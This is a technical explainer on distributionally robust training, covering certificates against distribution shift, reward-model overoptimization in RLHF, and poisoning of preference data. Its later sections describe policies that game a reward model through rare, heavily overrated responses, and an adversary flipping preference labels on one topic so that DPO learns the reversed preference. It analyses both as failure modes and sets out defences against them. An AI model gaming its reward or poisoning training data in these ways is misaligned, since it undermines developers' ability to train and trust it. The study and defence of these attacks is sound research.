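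Each figure comes from one training run. A rise of 4.4 points on 500 problems is about 1.7 standard errors if the two models' errors are independent, without counting variation between runs. On MBPP, a coding test, both robust versions scored more than 8 points above the original method, but ordinary fine-tuning on examples did about as well. When Jin and colleagues trained and tested on the school problems, with no shift, the robust versions scored 0.1 and 0.4 points below the original method. Jin and colleagues say they are targeting natural shift, and they list the lack of formal guarantees against adversarial or worst-case safety failures as a limitation of the method.

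## Do the guarantees hold when an adversary picks the shift after training?

A worst-case guarantee holds even if an adversary studies the trained model before choosing the shift, provided the shifted distribution lies in the ball. It can fail if the shift is larger than the radius, if the transport cost rules out that kind of change, or if training never found the true worst case. Preference training can create a harmful shift without an adversary, because a policy that maximises a reward model moves towards responses the reward model overrates.

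### Inside the ball

Once training has fixed a parameter θ, every Q in the ball satisfies

E_Q[ℓ(θ, ξ)] ≤ max over Q′ in B(P_n) of E_Q′[ℓ(θ, ξ)]

The right-hand side is the worst case for this θ, so it allows for an adversary who knows θ and the whole training sample. In the running example at ρ = 0.5, the worst shift for ERM raises the robust estimate's loss to 1.80. An adversary who knows the robust coefficient can raise it to 1.87, which is exactly the ceiling. Because that shift and the robust coefficient are in equilibrium, an adversary who committed to the shift before training would raise the loss just as much.

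Separate guarantees for each target are weaker against an adversary than one guarantee that covers every target. Suppose a developer tests a model on samples from 100 populations and computes an upper bound on the loss for each with a method that is right 95 per cent of the time. About five of the bounds will be too low, and a well-informed adversary would pick one of those five populations. A DRO bound covers the whole ball at once. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares DRO with conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from the ranking of held-out scores. Without a shift, both methods cover the distribution that produced the scores, but DRO also covers every other distribution in its ball.

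The ball is centred on the sample, whereas a real adversary starts from P*. As with any lasting shift, by the triangle inequality, a ball whose radius is r plus the distance from P* to the sample covers every Q within r of P*. That distance doesn't depend on Q, so the ball still covers Q even if the adversary chooses it after seeing everything.

In high dimensions, enlarging the radius to cover sampling error as well as the shift can make the model worse against that shift. With ten dimensions and 10,000 points, the distance from P* to the sample is about 0.40, ignoring constants. Guarding against a shift of 0.1 then takes a radius of 0.5, which lowers the robust coefficient in the running example from 0.90 to 0.42. Under the worst shift of size 0.1, the model trained with a radius of 0.5 has a loss of 1.43, compared with 1.20 for a model trained with a radius of 0.1.

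Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026) prove in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning* that moving the centre of an order-1 ball from the sample to P* changes the worst-case loss by at most W₁(P_n, P*) times the steepest slope of the loss. The developer can therefore keep the radius at r and add this amount to the ceiling. The estimate is then less cautious than it would be with a larger radius, but the ceiling still falls slowly with n in high dimensions.

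### Shifts outside the ball

If the shift's size r is larger than ρ, the loss can exceed the ceiling. For an order-1 ball, the excess is at most L × (r − ρ), where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the fastest rate at which it can rise as the data move. Squared loss has no such constant, but the square root of its worst-case value rises at the rate |θ| as r grows. The table shows the worst-case loss in the running example for a robust estimate trained at ρ = 0.5.

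| Size of the attack | ERM | Adjusted | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.11 | 1.87 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.61 | 2.49 |
| 2 | 9.00 | 7.81 | 4.00 |

The ceiling of 1.87 no longer holds in the last two rows. The robust estimate still does much better than ERM, because its smaller coefficient makes it less sensitive to attacks of any size. The bias correction also removes most of this benefit.

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the slope to certify models that were not trained robustly. Verification software computes an upper bound on how fast the loss can change with the input, and the certificate is the average loss plus this bound times the radius. The method assumes that inputs shift while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. The bound can be far too high. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, multiplying the layers' bounds gives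 1,024 for the whole network, even if the network never stretches distances between real inputs by nearly that much.

All these certificates depend on a radius that someone has to supply. Long and colleagues assume a known bound on the distance between the calibration and test distributions. A developer may be able to estimate such a bound for natural drift, but an adversary has no reason to stay within it.

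### Changes the transport cost forbids

If changing a label has infinite cost, a population with different preferences lies outside every ball, however large. For the developer whose annotators prefer the short answer 88 per cent of the time, suppose the new users prefer the long one equally often. The robust policy trained at ρ = 0.1 then has a loss of 1.37, far above its ceiling of 0.53, and ordinary DPO has a loss of 1.89. A policy that ignored the data would do better than both, with a loss of 0.69.

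A linear preference model can avoid this restriction, because swapping the features of the two responses has the same effect on the loss as reversing the label. A ball that lets features move far enough therefore covers reversed preferences in effect. But if the feature difference is 1 or −1, reversing enough comparisons to take a preference from 88 per cent to 12 requires a radius of 1.52 in an order-1 ball. The robust coefficient reaches zero at a radius of only 0.38, so a developer can't protect a strong preference against complete reversal and still learn it.

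*Available Guardrails* (2026) measures the damage in a related setting, selective prediction, where a system answers only when a certified rule indicates that it is likely to be right. When only the mix of labels changed, reweighting the data could repair the rule. With 30 per cent of requests out of scope, precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) fell to 0.75. Exact reweighting raised it to 0.94, but the system then answered only 46 per cent of requests.

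The paper's other test changes the correct answers but not the inputs, so reweighting by input can't help. At 5 per cent severity, recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 0.91 but roughly halved the share of requests answered. At 10 per cent, the recalibrated system answered no requests. Monitoring detected a 2.5 per cent change within 2,000 checks only 11.3 per cent of the time. If users sent the same prompts but their preferences reversed, the change would be just as hard to detect from the prompts alone.

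### When training misses the worst case

The in-ball guarantee uses the exact maximum over the ball. Linear models have formulas for this maximum, but neural networks usually require a search, and a search that fails to find it makes the model look safer than it is.

Suppose a developer in the running example trains against an adversary that can only shift all inputs by 0.5 in the same direction. The best coefficient is then 0.8, and the worst loss found in training is 1.20. An adversary who can use the whole ball of radius 0.5 raises the loss to 2.02.

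Standard adversarial training of neural networks takes several steps that increase the loss on each training input, pulls the result back into a small ball around the original input, and updates the network on the altered data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes this as an approximation to the worst case. This is a weakness because the quality of the approximation depends on the strength of the attack, the number of random restarts, the shape of the permitted changes and the capacity of the network.

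*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) treats this method as the special case of Wasserstein DRO with an infinite-order ball. A guarantee against such an attack carries over in part to an order-1 ball of radius μ, where the average move is at most μ. At most a fraction μ/ε of the data can then move further than ε. So if a system tolerates any move up to ε, going to the order-1 ball adds at most μ/ε to its failure probability. With ε = 0.5 and μ = 0.01, that is 2 percentage points. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) proves a guarantee with a similar term for predicting where a moving system can go.

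Finding the worst change to an input is NP-hard for networks built from units that output zero for negative inputs, which in effect rules out a fast method that always succeeds. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) made this search reliable for small shifts by using smooth units and replacing the adversary's fixed budget with a penalty of λ per unit of squared distance. At each training point ξ, the adversary then carries out the search that defines φ_λ(ξ) in the duality formula.

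If the loss is smooth, its curvature in the data is bounded. When the weight λ on the penalty for moving the data is large enough to outweigh that curvature, the loss minus the penalty has a single peak, and gradient ascent finds it. For linear regression with one feature, this condition is λ > θ². A small λ, which corresponds to a large budget, can leave several peaks, and the search may stop at the wrong one.

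Training alternates between finding the worst altered points and updating θ on the loss there. It took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM. Sinha and colleagues then proved that, with high probability, the worst-case loss over a ball of radius ρ around P* itself is at most

λρ² + (1/n) Σ φ_λ(ξᵢ) + (an allowance for sampling error)

for every θ, ρ and λ ≥ 0 at once. The radius needs no addition for the distance between P* and the sample. For a fixed and bounded class of models, the allowance shrinks like n^(−1/2), so this avoids the cost of the triangle inequality. An adversary may again choose Q after seeing θ.

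On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the robust network and the alternatives all classified at least 99 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. The robust network resisted small attacks best. But the published curves for the certificate leave out the allowance for sampling error, which Sinha and colleagues concede may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications. The single-peak condition held for only 98 per cent of the training images. For large attacks the method is only a heuristic, and other heuristics did better. The adversary in these experiments also couldn't change labels.

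A developer can avoid part of the allowance by computing the worst case around a set of test examples. That measures how sensitive the model is to changes in those examples, but it gives less information about P*.

### Shifts that recur or respond to the model

A deployed model may face a new shift every week. If a developer retrains 20 times on independent samples and each certificate has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. An adversary who can recognise a wrong certificate can wait for one before attacking.

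*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) proposes a certificate for changing conditions. A controller chooses among safety margins, some of which have passed a test showing that their failure probability was below a certified level. At each decision, the controller calculates the most that probability could have risen since the test. If the limit on failure probability is 5 per cent and the certified level is 3 per cent, a margin stays eligible as long as the possible rise is at most 2 percentage points. The controller picks the smallest eligible margin, or the largest available one if none is eligible. The guarantee covers every decision, but it requires a valid bound on drift. Engineers may have such a bound for a physical system, but nobody has a comparable one for how fast a hostile group of users can change what it sends.

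Without such a bound, a certificate can fail without warning. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) checks whether an updated model performs worse than the old one on live traffic. Its confidence intervals failed to contain a moving target value 6.4 per cent of the time under smooth drift and 15.9 per cent under adversarial bursts. In paired runs, restarting the calculation on a sliding window of recent data cut the miss rate under bursts from 15.6 to 6.5 per cent and almost eliminated misses under smooth drift.

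*Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) uses the triangle inequality to add up the possible errors in a robot's own motion and in its knowledge of its surroundings, which gives a radius for planning. Whenever a plan exists at a given step, it is safe, but the paper leaves open whether the robot will always have a safe plan at the next step.

Chen and colleagues study a learner who faces a simulated adversary. After each observation, the adversary chooses a new distribution from a ball around the data so far. The learner's average decision approaches the robust optimum for P*. In ten dimensions with an order-1 ball, halving the bound on the remaining gap takes about 1,000 times as many observations. The theorem assumes that all observations come from P*, so it doesn't cover an adversary who keeps shifting the incoming data.

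Sometimes the model causes the shift. For example, applicants change their finances once they know how a lender scores them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of such feedback to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. The distribution in use then depends on the model, and is written P(θ), and the ball moves whenever the developer retrains.

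In *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026) repeatedly collect data under the current model and fit a robust model to that data. If the loss is strongly convex in the model parameters θ and the data distribution changes little enough when the model changes, the procedure converges to a stable point, where retraining no longer changes the model. If the search for the worst case is approximate, the procedure converges to a region around that point.

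A stable model may not be the best one. Suppose a lender who gives a signal weight θ earns θ times the signal's value, minus a cost of θ²/2. As applicants learn to game the signal, its value falls from 1 to 1 − θ/4. A lender who treats the current value as fixed sets θ equal to it, and repeated retraining settles at θ = 0.8, with a net return of 0.32. A lender who anticipated the gaming would choose θ = 0.67 and earn 0.33. Wang and colleagues bound this gap. Anticipating the response requires a model of how people will behave, and *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) uses a robust method to protect against errors in that model.

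### The policy as the adversary

In RLHF, training the policy shifts the distribution of responses towards those that the reward model scores too highly. This resembles an attack by someone who knows the reward model, even if nobody intends any harm.

The KL divergence from the reference policy measures the size of this shift. Write e for the reward model's error, the score minus the true reward, and suppose e is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s for responses from the reference policy. The duality argument for KL balls then shows that any policy with a divergence of at most K has an average error of at most

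s√(2K)

With s = 0.5 and K = 10, the reward model overrates the policy's responses by at most 2.2 on average. This bound holds for any policy inside the ball, even one chosen with perfect knowledge of the reward model. But K depends on how long and how hard the developer trains the policy, so the developer can't treat the shift as external.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as K grows. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used labels from a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising.

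One of their methods, best-of-n sampling, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other is reinforcement learning. Writing d for √K, the gold scores followed these formulas:

| Method | Gold score |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(a − bd) |
| Reinforcement learning | d(a − b log d) |

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, the formula peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero when K reaches four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero when K reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

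If the true reward and the error were independent, normal and equally variable, half of any gain in the proxy score would be a gain in true reward, however hard the policy was optimised. Since the true reward falls instead, the error must change as the policy moves away from the reference policy, or have a distribution with a different shape. In either case, a guarantee based on errors measured near the reference policy can be much too optimistic.

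Larger proxies and more data delayed or reduced the decline. A KL penalty made training stop earlier on the same curve but didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on training settings. The penalty thus works like a limit on the size of the shift and doesn't make the reward model more accurate within it.

### What newer measurements add

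The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and similar methods also deteriorate at high KL divergences, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. It also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the deterioration, but by less each time. Retraining moves the centre of the ball to where the policy now is, much as a lender might retrain its model after applicants have adapted.

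A divergence limit that is safe for one model may not suit another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that the amount of divergence that helped a model depended on its size. It also found that well-tuned training with a KL penalty stayed stable, while training on the same kind of reward became unstable when a bonus for varied responses replaced the penalty.

The path a policy takes during training may also matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests training in stages, with the current policy becoming the new reference policy after each stage. In theory, k stages with penalty β lead to the same policy as one stage with penalty β/k. The proxy scores were indeed similar, but the staged version had a significantly higher true reward. A bound that depends only on the final divergence can't explain that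 difference.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move for a given amount of data. In their model, true rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and a policy chooses among the responses relevant to a prompt. With M comparisons, its expected gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The K in this bound comes from the same argument as s√(2K) above. The logarithm comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so the policy knows nothing about the rest, and the largest of m normal variables is typically about σ√(2 log m).

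The useful divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 supports about 6.2 more units of KL and, if p = 1 and K isn't the limit, raises the maximum gain by only 37 per cent. A developer who moves the policy further than the data support gets no more true reward and risks a decline.

Experiments tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, the predicted curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score. A curve in log M explained 99.0 per cent, a curve in √M 80 per cent and a straight line 57 per cent. The slow growth is therefore better established than its exact form. The pattern persisted when a third of the labels were wrong.

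These experiments reweighted or selected responses from a fixed policy and didn't train a new one. They also used a model rather than human judgments as the gold standard. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and policy training to future work. A policy in training can learn to produce responses that the reference policy almost never would.

### When a KL limit isn't enough

The bound s√(2K) relies on extreme values being rare under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that no such bound exists for heavy-tailed errors, whose tail probability falls more slowly than any exponential. With such errors, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected score while its KL divergence from the reference is arbitrarily small.

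Suppose the probability that the error exceeds t is 1/t³, for t above 1. A policy could give responses with an error above 1,000 once in 100 responses and otherwise behave like the reference. Its expected score would rise by about 15, and its KL from the reference would be 0.15. If it instead gave responses with an error above a million once in 100,000 responses, the expected score would still rise by about 15, but the KL would be 0.0003. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, a rise of 15 from error alone would require a KL of at least 112.

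The user gains nothing from these higher scores, since the policy behaves almost exactly as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim at it. By contrast, if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, loosening the penalty leads to ever higher true reward.

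The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models overrates. A policy that used the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would have a KL of about 13 and a score only 0.026 higher, so using it would be an ineffective way to exploit the reward model. But the errors are probably not independent of the true reward, and later reward models may have heavier tails. Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out the catastrophe, but not milder over-optimisation.

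Another remedy is to measure the shift with Rényi divergence, as *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does. Rényi divergence counts large increases in a response's probability much more heavily than KL does. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 for the first policy above and 18.4 for the second. It rises as the cheating becomes rarer and more extreme, while KL falls towards zero, so a limit on Rényi divergence would stop both policies.

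In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, the gold score rose and then declined under a KL penalty but stayed steadier under a Rényi penalty. Higher Rényi orders also kept the proxy closer to the gold score when the researchers attacked the reward through chosen tokens. The method is most useful if real reward errors have heavy tails, but tests by Kwa and colleagues mostly didn't find them.

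### Pessimistic rewards

A developer can also make the reward model cautious where it is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score for each response with a distribution p over its possible rewards, which might come from an ensemble, several reward models trained separately. An adversary then picks a less favourable distribution Q and pays β for each unit of KL between Q and p:

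min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β) and rescaling, which makes low rewards more likely. The right-hand side is the pessimistic reward, which replaces the ordinary score in policy training.

Suppose a response has a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 otherwise, so the mean is 0. At β = 10, the adversary raises the probability of −9 from 0.1 to 0.23. The expected reward falls to −1.3, and the adversary's penalty for changing the distribution adds back 0.7, for a total of −0.6. At β = 1, the same change carries a smaller penalty, and the adversary makes −9 almost certain.

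| β | Pessimistic reward | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.6 | −0.45 |
| 1 | −6.7 | −4.5 |
| 0.1 | −8.8 | −45 |

A response with a guaranteed reward of −1 would score lower than this one at β = 10 but much higher at β = 1.

The formula connects three rules that developers already use to combine an ensemble's scores. It approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks. If the rewards are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance, which is the common rule of subtracting a multiple of the variance. The last column applies this variance rule to the example, where the variance is 9. It isn't cautious enough at β = 1 because the rare outcome is so bad, and at β = 0.1 it gives −45, far below any possible reward. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as a default, since a small ensemble can't estimate the rest of the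 distribution well. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a relative error of about 71 per cent for five models.

For simplicity, they use the same β here as in the penalty that keeps the policy near the reference, but they note that the two needn't match. If they are equal, a developer who lowers β to let the policy move further also makes the adversary stronger. At the common setting of 0.1, the example's reward is close to the worst case. Separate values let the developer set the adversary's strength independently of how far the policy can move.

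The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how much the exact formula improves a trained policy. But its definition of the pessimistic reward guarantees that, if the true reward has distribution Q, the expected true reward is at least the pessimistic reward minus β KL(Q ‖ p). This bound applies to any response the policy chooses, so it still holds if the policy learns how the ensemble works.

The guarantee is useful only if p gives some probability to what can go wrong. If every model in the ensemble gives a response a reward of 1 but its true reward is −9, the KL is infinite and the pessimistic reward is still 1. Models trained on the same comparisons can easily share such an error, and training a policy on their combined score rewards it for finding the error.

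## What happens when the adversary changes the training data?

DRO protects against changes that happen after training, and it can make matters worse when an adversary has already changed the training data. A ball around a corrupted sample may not contain the clean distribution, and optimizing for the worst case tends to give planted examples more influence. Other estimators give suspicious examples less weight, and some also protect against a later shift. For preference data, a correction can undo random label errors, but it can do harm when an adversary chooses which labels to flip.

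### Who moves first

With contaminated data, the opponent moves before the developer fixes θ. Blanchet and colleagues argue that the developer can then be more optimistic than in DRO, because it may be possible to reverse the damage. This leads to a min-min problem:

min over θ of min over Q in R(P_n) of E_Q[ℓ(θ, ξ)]

R(P_n) is the rectification set, which contains the distributions that the sample might have come from before anyone tampered with it.

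In the earlier example, seven of ten replies favoured short answers, and the worst case at a radius of 0.1 gave a forecast of 0.6. A developer who instead suspects that one reply was recorded wrongly takes the best case and forecasts 0.8, because the replies agree most if the error is among the three that favoured long answers. If all three people do like long answers, the optimistic estimator has treated one person's real preference as an error because it was in the minority.

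According to Kuhn and colleagues, optimising for the best distribution in an ambiguity set reproduces many estimators from classical robust statistics. They also credit Peter Huber with coining "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that cope with outliers, so the term originally referred to contamination.

Huber's own model of contamination, from 1964, treats the observed data as a mixture:

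P_obs = (1 − ε)P* + εA

Here ε is the contaminated fraction, and A can be any distribution. Random label flips are a special case in which A is P* with every label swapped. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) uses a stronger model, in which the adversary inspects the full sample and then replaces a fraction ε of the points with arbitrary points.

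### How DRO can make contamination worse

Suppose an adversary moves 1 per cent of the points a distance of 100, which is large compared with the spread of the clean data. This shifts the sample by 0.01 × 100 = 1 in order-1 Wasserstein distance and by √(0.01 × 100²) = 10 in order 2. An order-2 ball of radius 0.5 then does not contain P*, and the min-max value may not bound the loss on the clean source. Enlarging the ball to a radius of 10 would not help in the running example, because the robust coefficient already reaches zero at a radius of 0.71.

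A less extreme attack can also do a lot of damage. In the running example, where the true coefficient is 1, suppose the adversary replaces 1 per cent of the data with points at x = 5 and y = −5. The table gives the coefficients for an unlimited sample, with the adjusted estimates calculated from the general formula.

| Estimate | Clean data | With 1% planted points |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.00 | 0.60 |
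| Robust, ρ = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Adjusted, ρ = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.5 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Adjusted, ρ = 0.5 | 0.89 | Undefined |

The planted points lower the ERM coefficient, and the robust penalty lowers it further. At ρ = 0.5, the planted points reduce the robust coefficient to zero. The worst-case distribution moves each input in proportion to its error, so the planted 1 per cent uses about 31 per cent of the DRO adversary's budget at ρ = 0.1. If the planted points had raised the coefficient, the penalty would have partly offset the increase, so DRO doesn't worsen every attack. But Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, point to simple regression problems in which contamination drives the excess loss of standard Wasserstein DRO to infinity.

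The bias adjustment doesn't help because it estimates the curvature C and the sensitivity slope H from the same corrupted sample. In this example, the planted points raise the estimated curvature from 2 to 2.48. The adjustment removes the shrinkage added by robust training and returns the coefficient to about 0.6, but the error of 0.4 caused by the adversary remains.

Divergence balls have a more direct weakness, because they give more weight to examples with high loss, and a wrong label often produces a high loss. Suppose 1 per cent of the comparisons are mislabelled and have a loss of 5, while the rest have a loss of 0.5. With the exponential weights of KL DPO and a temperature of 1, each mislabelled comparison gets e^4.5, or about 90, times the weight of a correct one. The mislabelled 1 per cent then receives about 48 per cent of the total weight. A chi-squared ball of radius 1 gives it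 about 11 per cent, which is still eleven times its share of the data.

### Estimators that expect outliers

A simple remedy is to ignore the examples with the highest losses and apply DRO to the rest, as *DORO* (2021) proposes. In the version that *Contextures* (2025) describes, the algorithm sorts each batch by loss before it computes the worst case. In the example above, ignoring the top 1 per cent removes the bad comparisons.

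But people whom the model serves badly also have high losses. If 3 per cent of the comparisons came from such a group and had a loss of 6, the algorithm would discard some of the group's comparisons and keep the bad ones. No method can fully avoid this problem. The lower bound in *DORO* compares two situations, one in which the high-loss points are genuine and one in which they are contamination. Both produce identical data, so an estimator has to give the same answer in both.

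*Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) moves suspicious points instead of discarding them. It solves the min-min problem with a transport cost equal to distance raised to the power r, where r is between 0 and 1. With r = ½, the transport cost is 10 for moving one point a distance of 100, and 100 for moving 100 points a distance of 1 each. The method therefore moves a few distant points a long way back and leaves the others alone. With squared distance, those costs are 10,000 and 100, so the method pulls all the points towards each other, including the clean ones.

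To estimate the centre of a data set with absolute error as the loss, this method starts from the median and moves the points with the largest losses first. When used to fit a surface to option prices, it produced surfaces 30.4 per cent smoother than the baselines and reduced the average percentage error by 6.3 per cent. These results concern accuracy on data like the clean sample, not protection against a later shift.

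Nietert and colleagues keep the min-max form but define the ball differently. Their distance is the smallest Wasserstein distance possible after removing a fraction ε of the mass. With this change alone, the worst-case distribution could put a fraction ε of its mass anywhere, so they also require each distribution in the ball to have a bounded spread.

The dual formula shows how this protects the estimate. For each data point, the DRO adversary chooses the destination with the highest net value, which is the damage minus a penalty for distance from the point and now also a penalty for distance from the centre of the data. A planted point far from the centre incurs a large penalty whether it stays where it is or is moved back, so its net value is low. The formula averages over only the fraction 1 − ε of the data with the highest net values, which excludes the planted point.

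For a loss whose slope in the data is at most L at the best parameter, the excess loss on the clean distribution is at most a constant times

L(ρ + √(dε))

where d is the dimension of the data and the spread has been scaled to 1 in each direction. Nietert and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor in general. With 1 per cent contamination, √(dε) is 0.1 in one dimension and 3.2 in 1,000 dimensions. If the best loss depends on only k directions in the data, k replaces d. To match these bounds, the developer has to know the size of the Wasserstein perturbation and either ε or the spread of the clean data, at least roughly. Upper bounds on these quantities also give a guarantee, but a weaker one.

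This guarantee has an important limit for a developer who worries about users, because the transport and the outliers in the model both affect the training data, and the excess loss is measured on the clean source. Li and colleagues criticise earlier methods that put contamination and later shift into one ambiguity set, partly because some of them don't reduce to ordinary outlier-robust estimation when the shift is zero.

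Their own method first corrects for the contamination and then protects against the shift. For a linear model and an order-1 ball, contamination affects the average loss but not the penalty on the coefficients. During training, the algorithm computes weighted averages of the inputs with a robust mean estimator, so a small fraction of bad points can't change them much. If the clean inputs have bounded covariance, the resulting worst-case loss around P* is within order √ε of the lowest possible, whatever the dimension. This requires on the order of d/ε samples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

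The theorem covers convex losses with a bounded slope. The DPO loss of a log-linear policy has this form, though squared error does not. The guarantee should therefore extend to preference data in which an adversary has changed a known fraction of the comparisons. However, √ε is large at the error rates researchers have estimated for the HH data. For example, it is 0.5 at ε = 0.25, before any constants.

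### Correcting random label flips

If labels flip at random, a developer knows much more about A than Huber's model assumes and can use that knowledge. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this for preference training. Suppose each label flips independently with a known probability ε below one half. Write ℓ for the DPO loss with the label as recorded and ℓ_swap for the loss with the two responses exchanged. The noise-corrected loss is

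[(1 − ε)ℓ − ε ℓ_swap] / (1 − 2ε)

The corrected loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on clean labels. Let a be the loss under the correct label and b the loss under the wrong one. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is correct, and the numerator of the corrected loss is (1 − ε)a − εb. With probability ε it is wrong, and the numerator is (1 − ε)b − εa. In the average, the b terms cancel and the a terms sum to [(1 − ε)² − ε²]a = (1 − 2ε)a. Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves a.

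The developer's annotators prefer the short answer 88 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward lead of 2. Flipping a quarter of the labels lowers the recorded share to 69 per cent. The table also includes conservative DPO, an earlier method that adds ε ℓ_swap instead of subtracting it.

| Method | Implied share preferring short | Reward lead |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.88 | 2.00 |
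| DPO on flipped labels | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0.88 | 2.00 |

Like Xie and Huo's adjustment, the noise correction removes a bias, but this bias comes from mistakes in the data rather than from a deliberate hedge. A developer who also expects the share to fall by up to 0.1 in use can correct the labels first and then train robustly, which gives a lead of 1.27, compared with 0.36 for robust training on the uncorrected labels.

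The correction makes the estimate noisier. For log-linear policies, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), so at a flip rate of 25 per cent a developer needs about four times as much data for the same error bound. They tested the method on film reviews with 40 per cent of the preference labels flipped at random. After 1,000 training steps, the noise-corrected policy had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. The true flip rate in the HH data is unknown, so they assumed 10 per cent. The corrected version of a seven-billion-parameter model improved its win rate over the starting model by 51 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for DPO.

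Assuming too high an error rate can leave training with no optimum. If the true rate in the example is 25 per cent and the developer assumes 39 (the two estimates for the HH data), the corrected share is (0.69 − 0.39)/0.22, or 1.36. The model's probability can't reach 1.36, so the corrected loss keeps falling as the reward lead grows. Assuming too low a rate is safer, because the correction then removes only part of the bias. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning the rate by cross-validation, but the held-out labels contain errors too.

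### When an adversary chooses the flips

The cancellation in the proof requires every label to have the same chance of being flipped. Suppose people prefer the short answer 88 per cent of the time on every topic. An adversary flips all the comparisons on one topic, which makes up 5 per cent of the data, and leaves the rest alone. The model can learn a separate lead for that topic. The developer knows that the overall flip rate is 5 per cent and applies the correction for that rate.

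| | True lead | DPO | Noise-corrected DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked topic | 2.0 | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| Other topics | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

On the attacked topic, DPO learns the reversed preference, and the correction exaggerates it. The correction also overstates the preference on the other topics, where no labels were flipped. It strengthens every update by the same amount, ε/(1 − 2ε) in units where the ordinary DPO update is at most 1, so it pushes harder in the wrong direction on a flipped comparison. With random flips, the correctly labelled comparisons outweigh this effect, but the attacked topic has no correctly labelled comparisons.

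*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a defence that doesn't assume flips are random. It relies on the fact that, in log-linear DPO, flipping a label changes that comparison's gradient by βv whatever the current θ, where v is again the feature difference. A developer can therefore calculate in advance how much damage each flip could do, without knowing which labels are false. The defence removes the K comparisons whose flips could do the most damage, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips.

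The gap between the gradient of this trimmed loss and that of DPO on clean data has two parts. The first is the bias from discarding good comparisons, which is at most 4βK/N if the features have length at most 1 and N is the number of comparisons. The second is the effect of flips among the remaining comparisons, which is at most Kδ/(N − K), where δ is the largest potential damage among them. The bound holds for every set of K flips at once, so it covers an adversary who knows the defence. The bound is most useful when a few comparisons have much larger effects than the rest. In the example with a single feature, every comparison has the same potential for damage, so trimming cannot lower δ.

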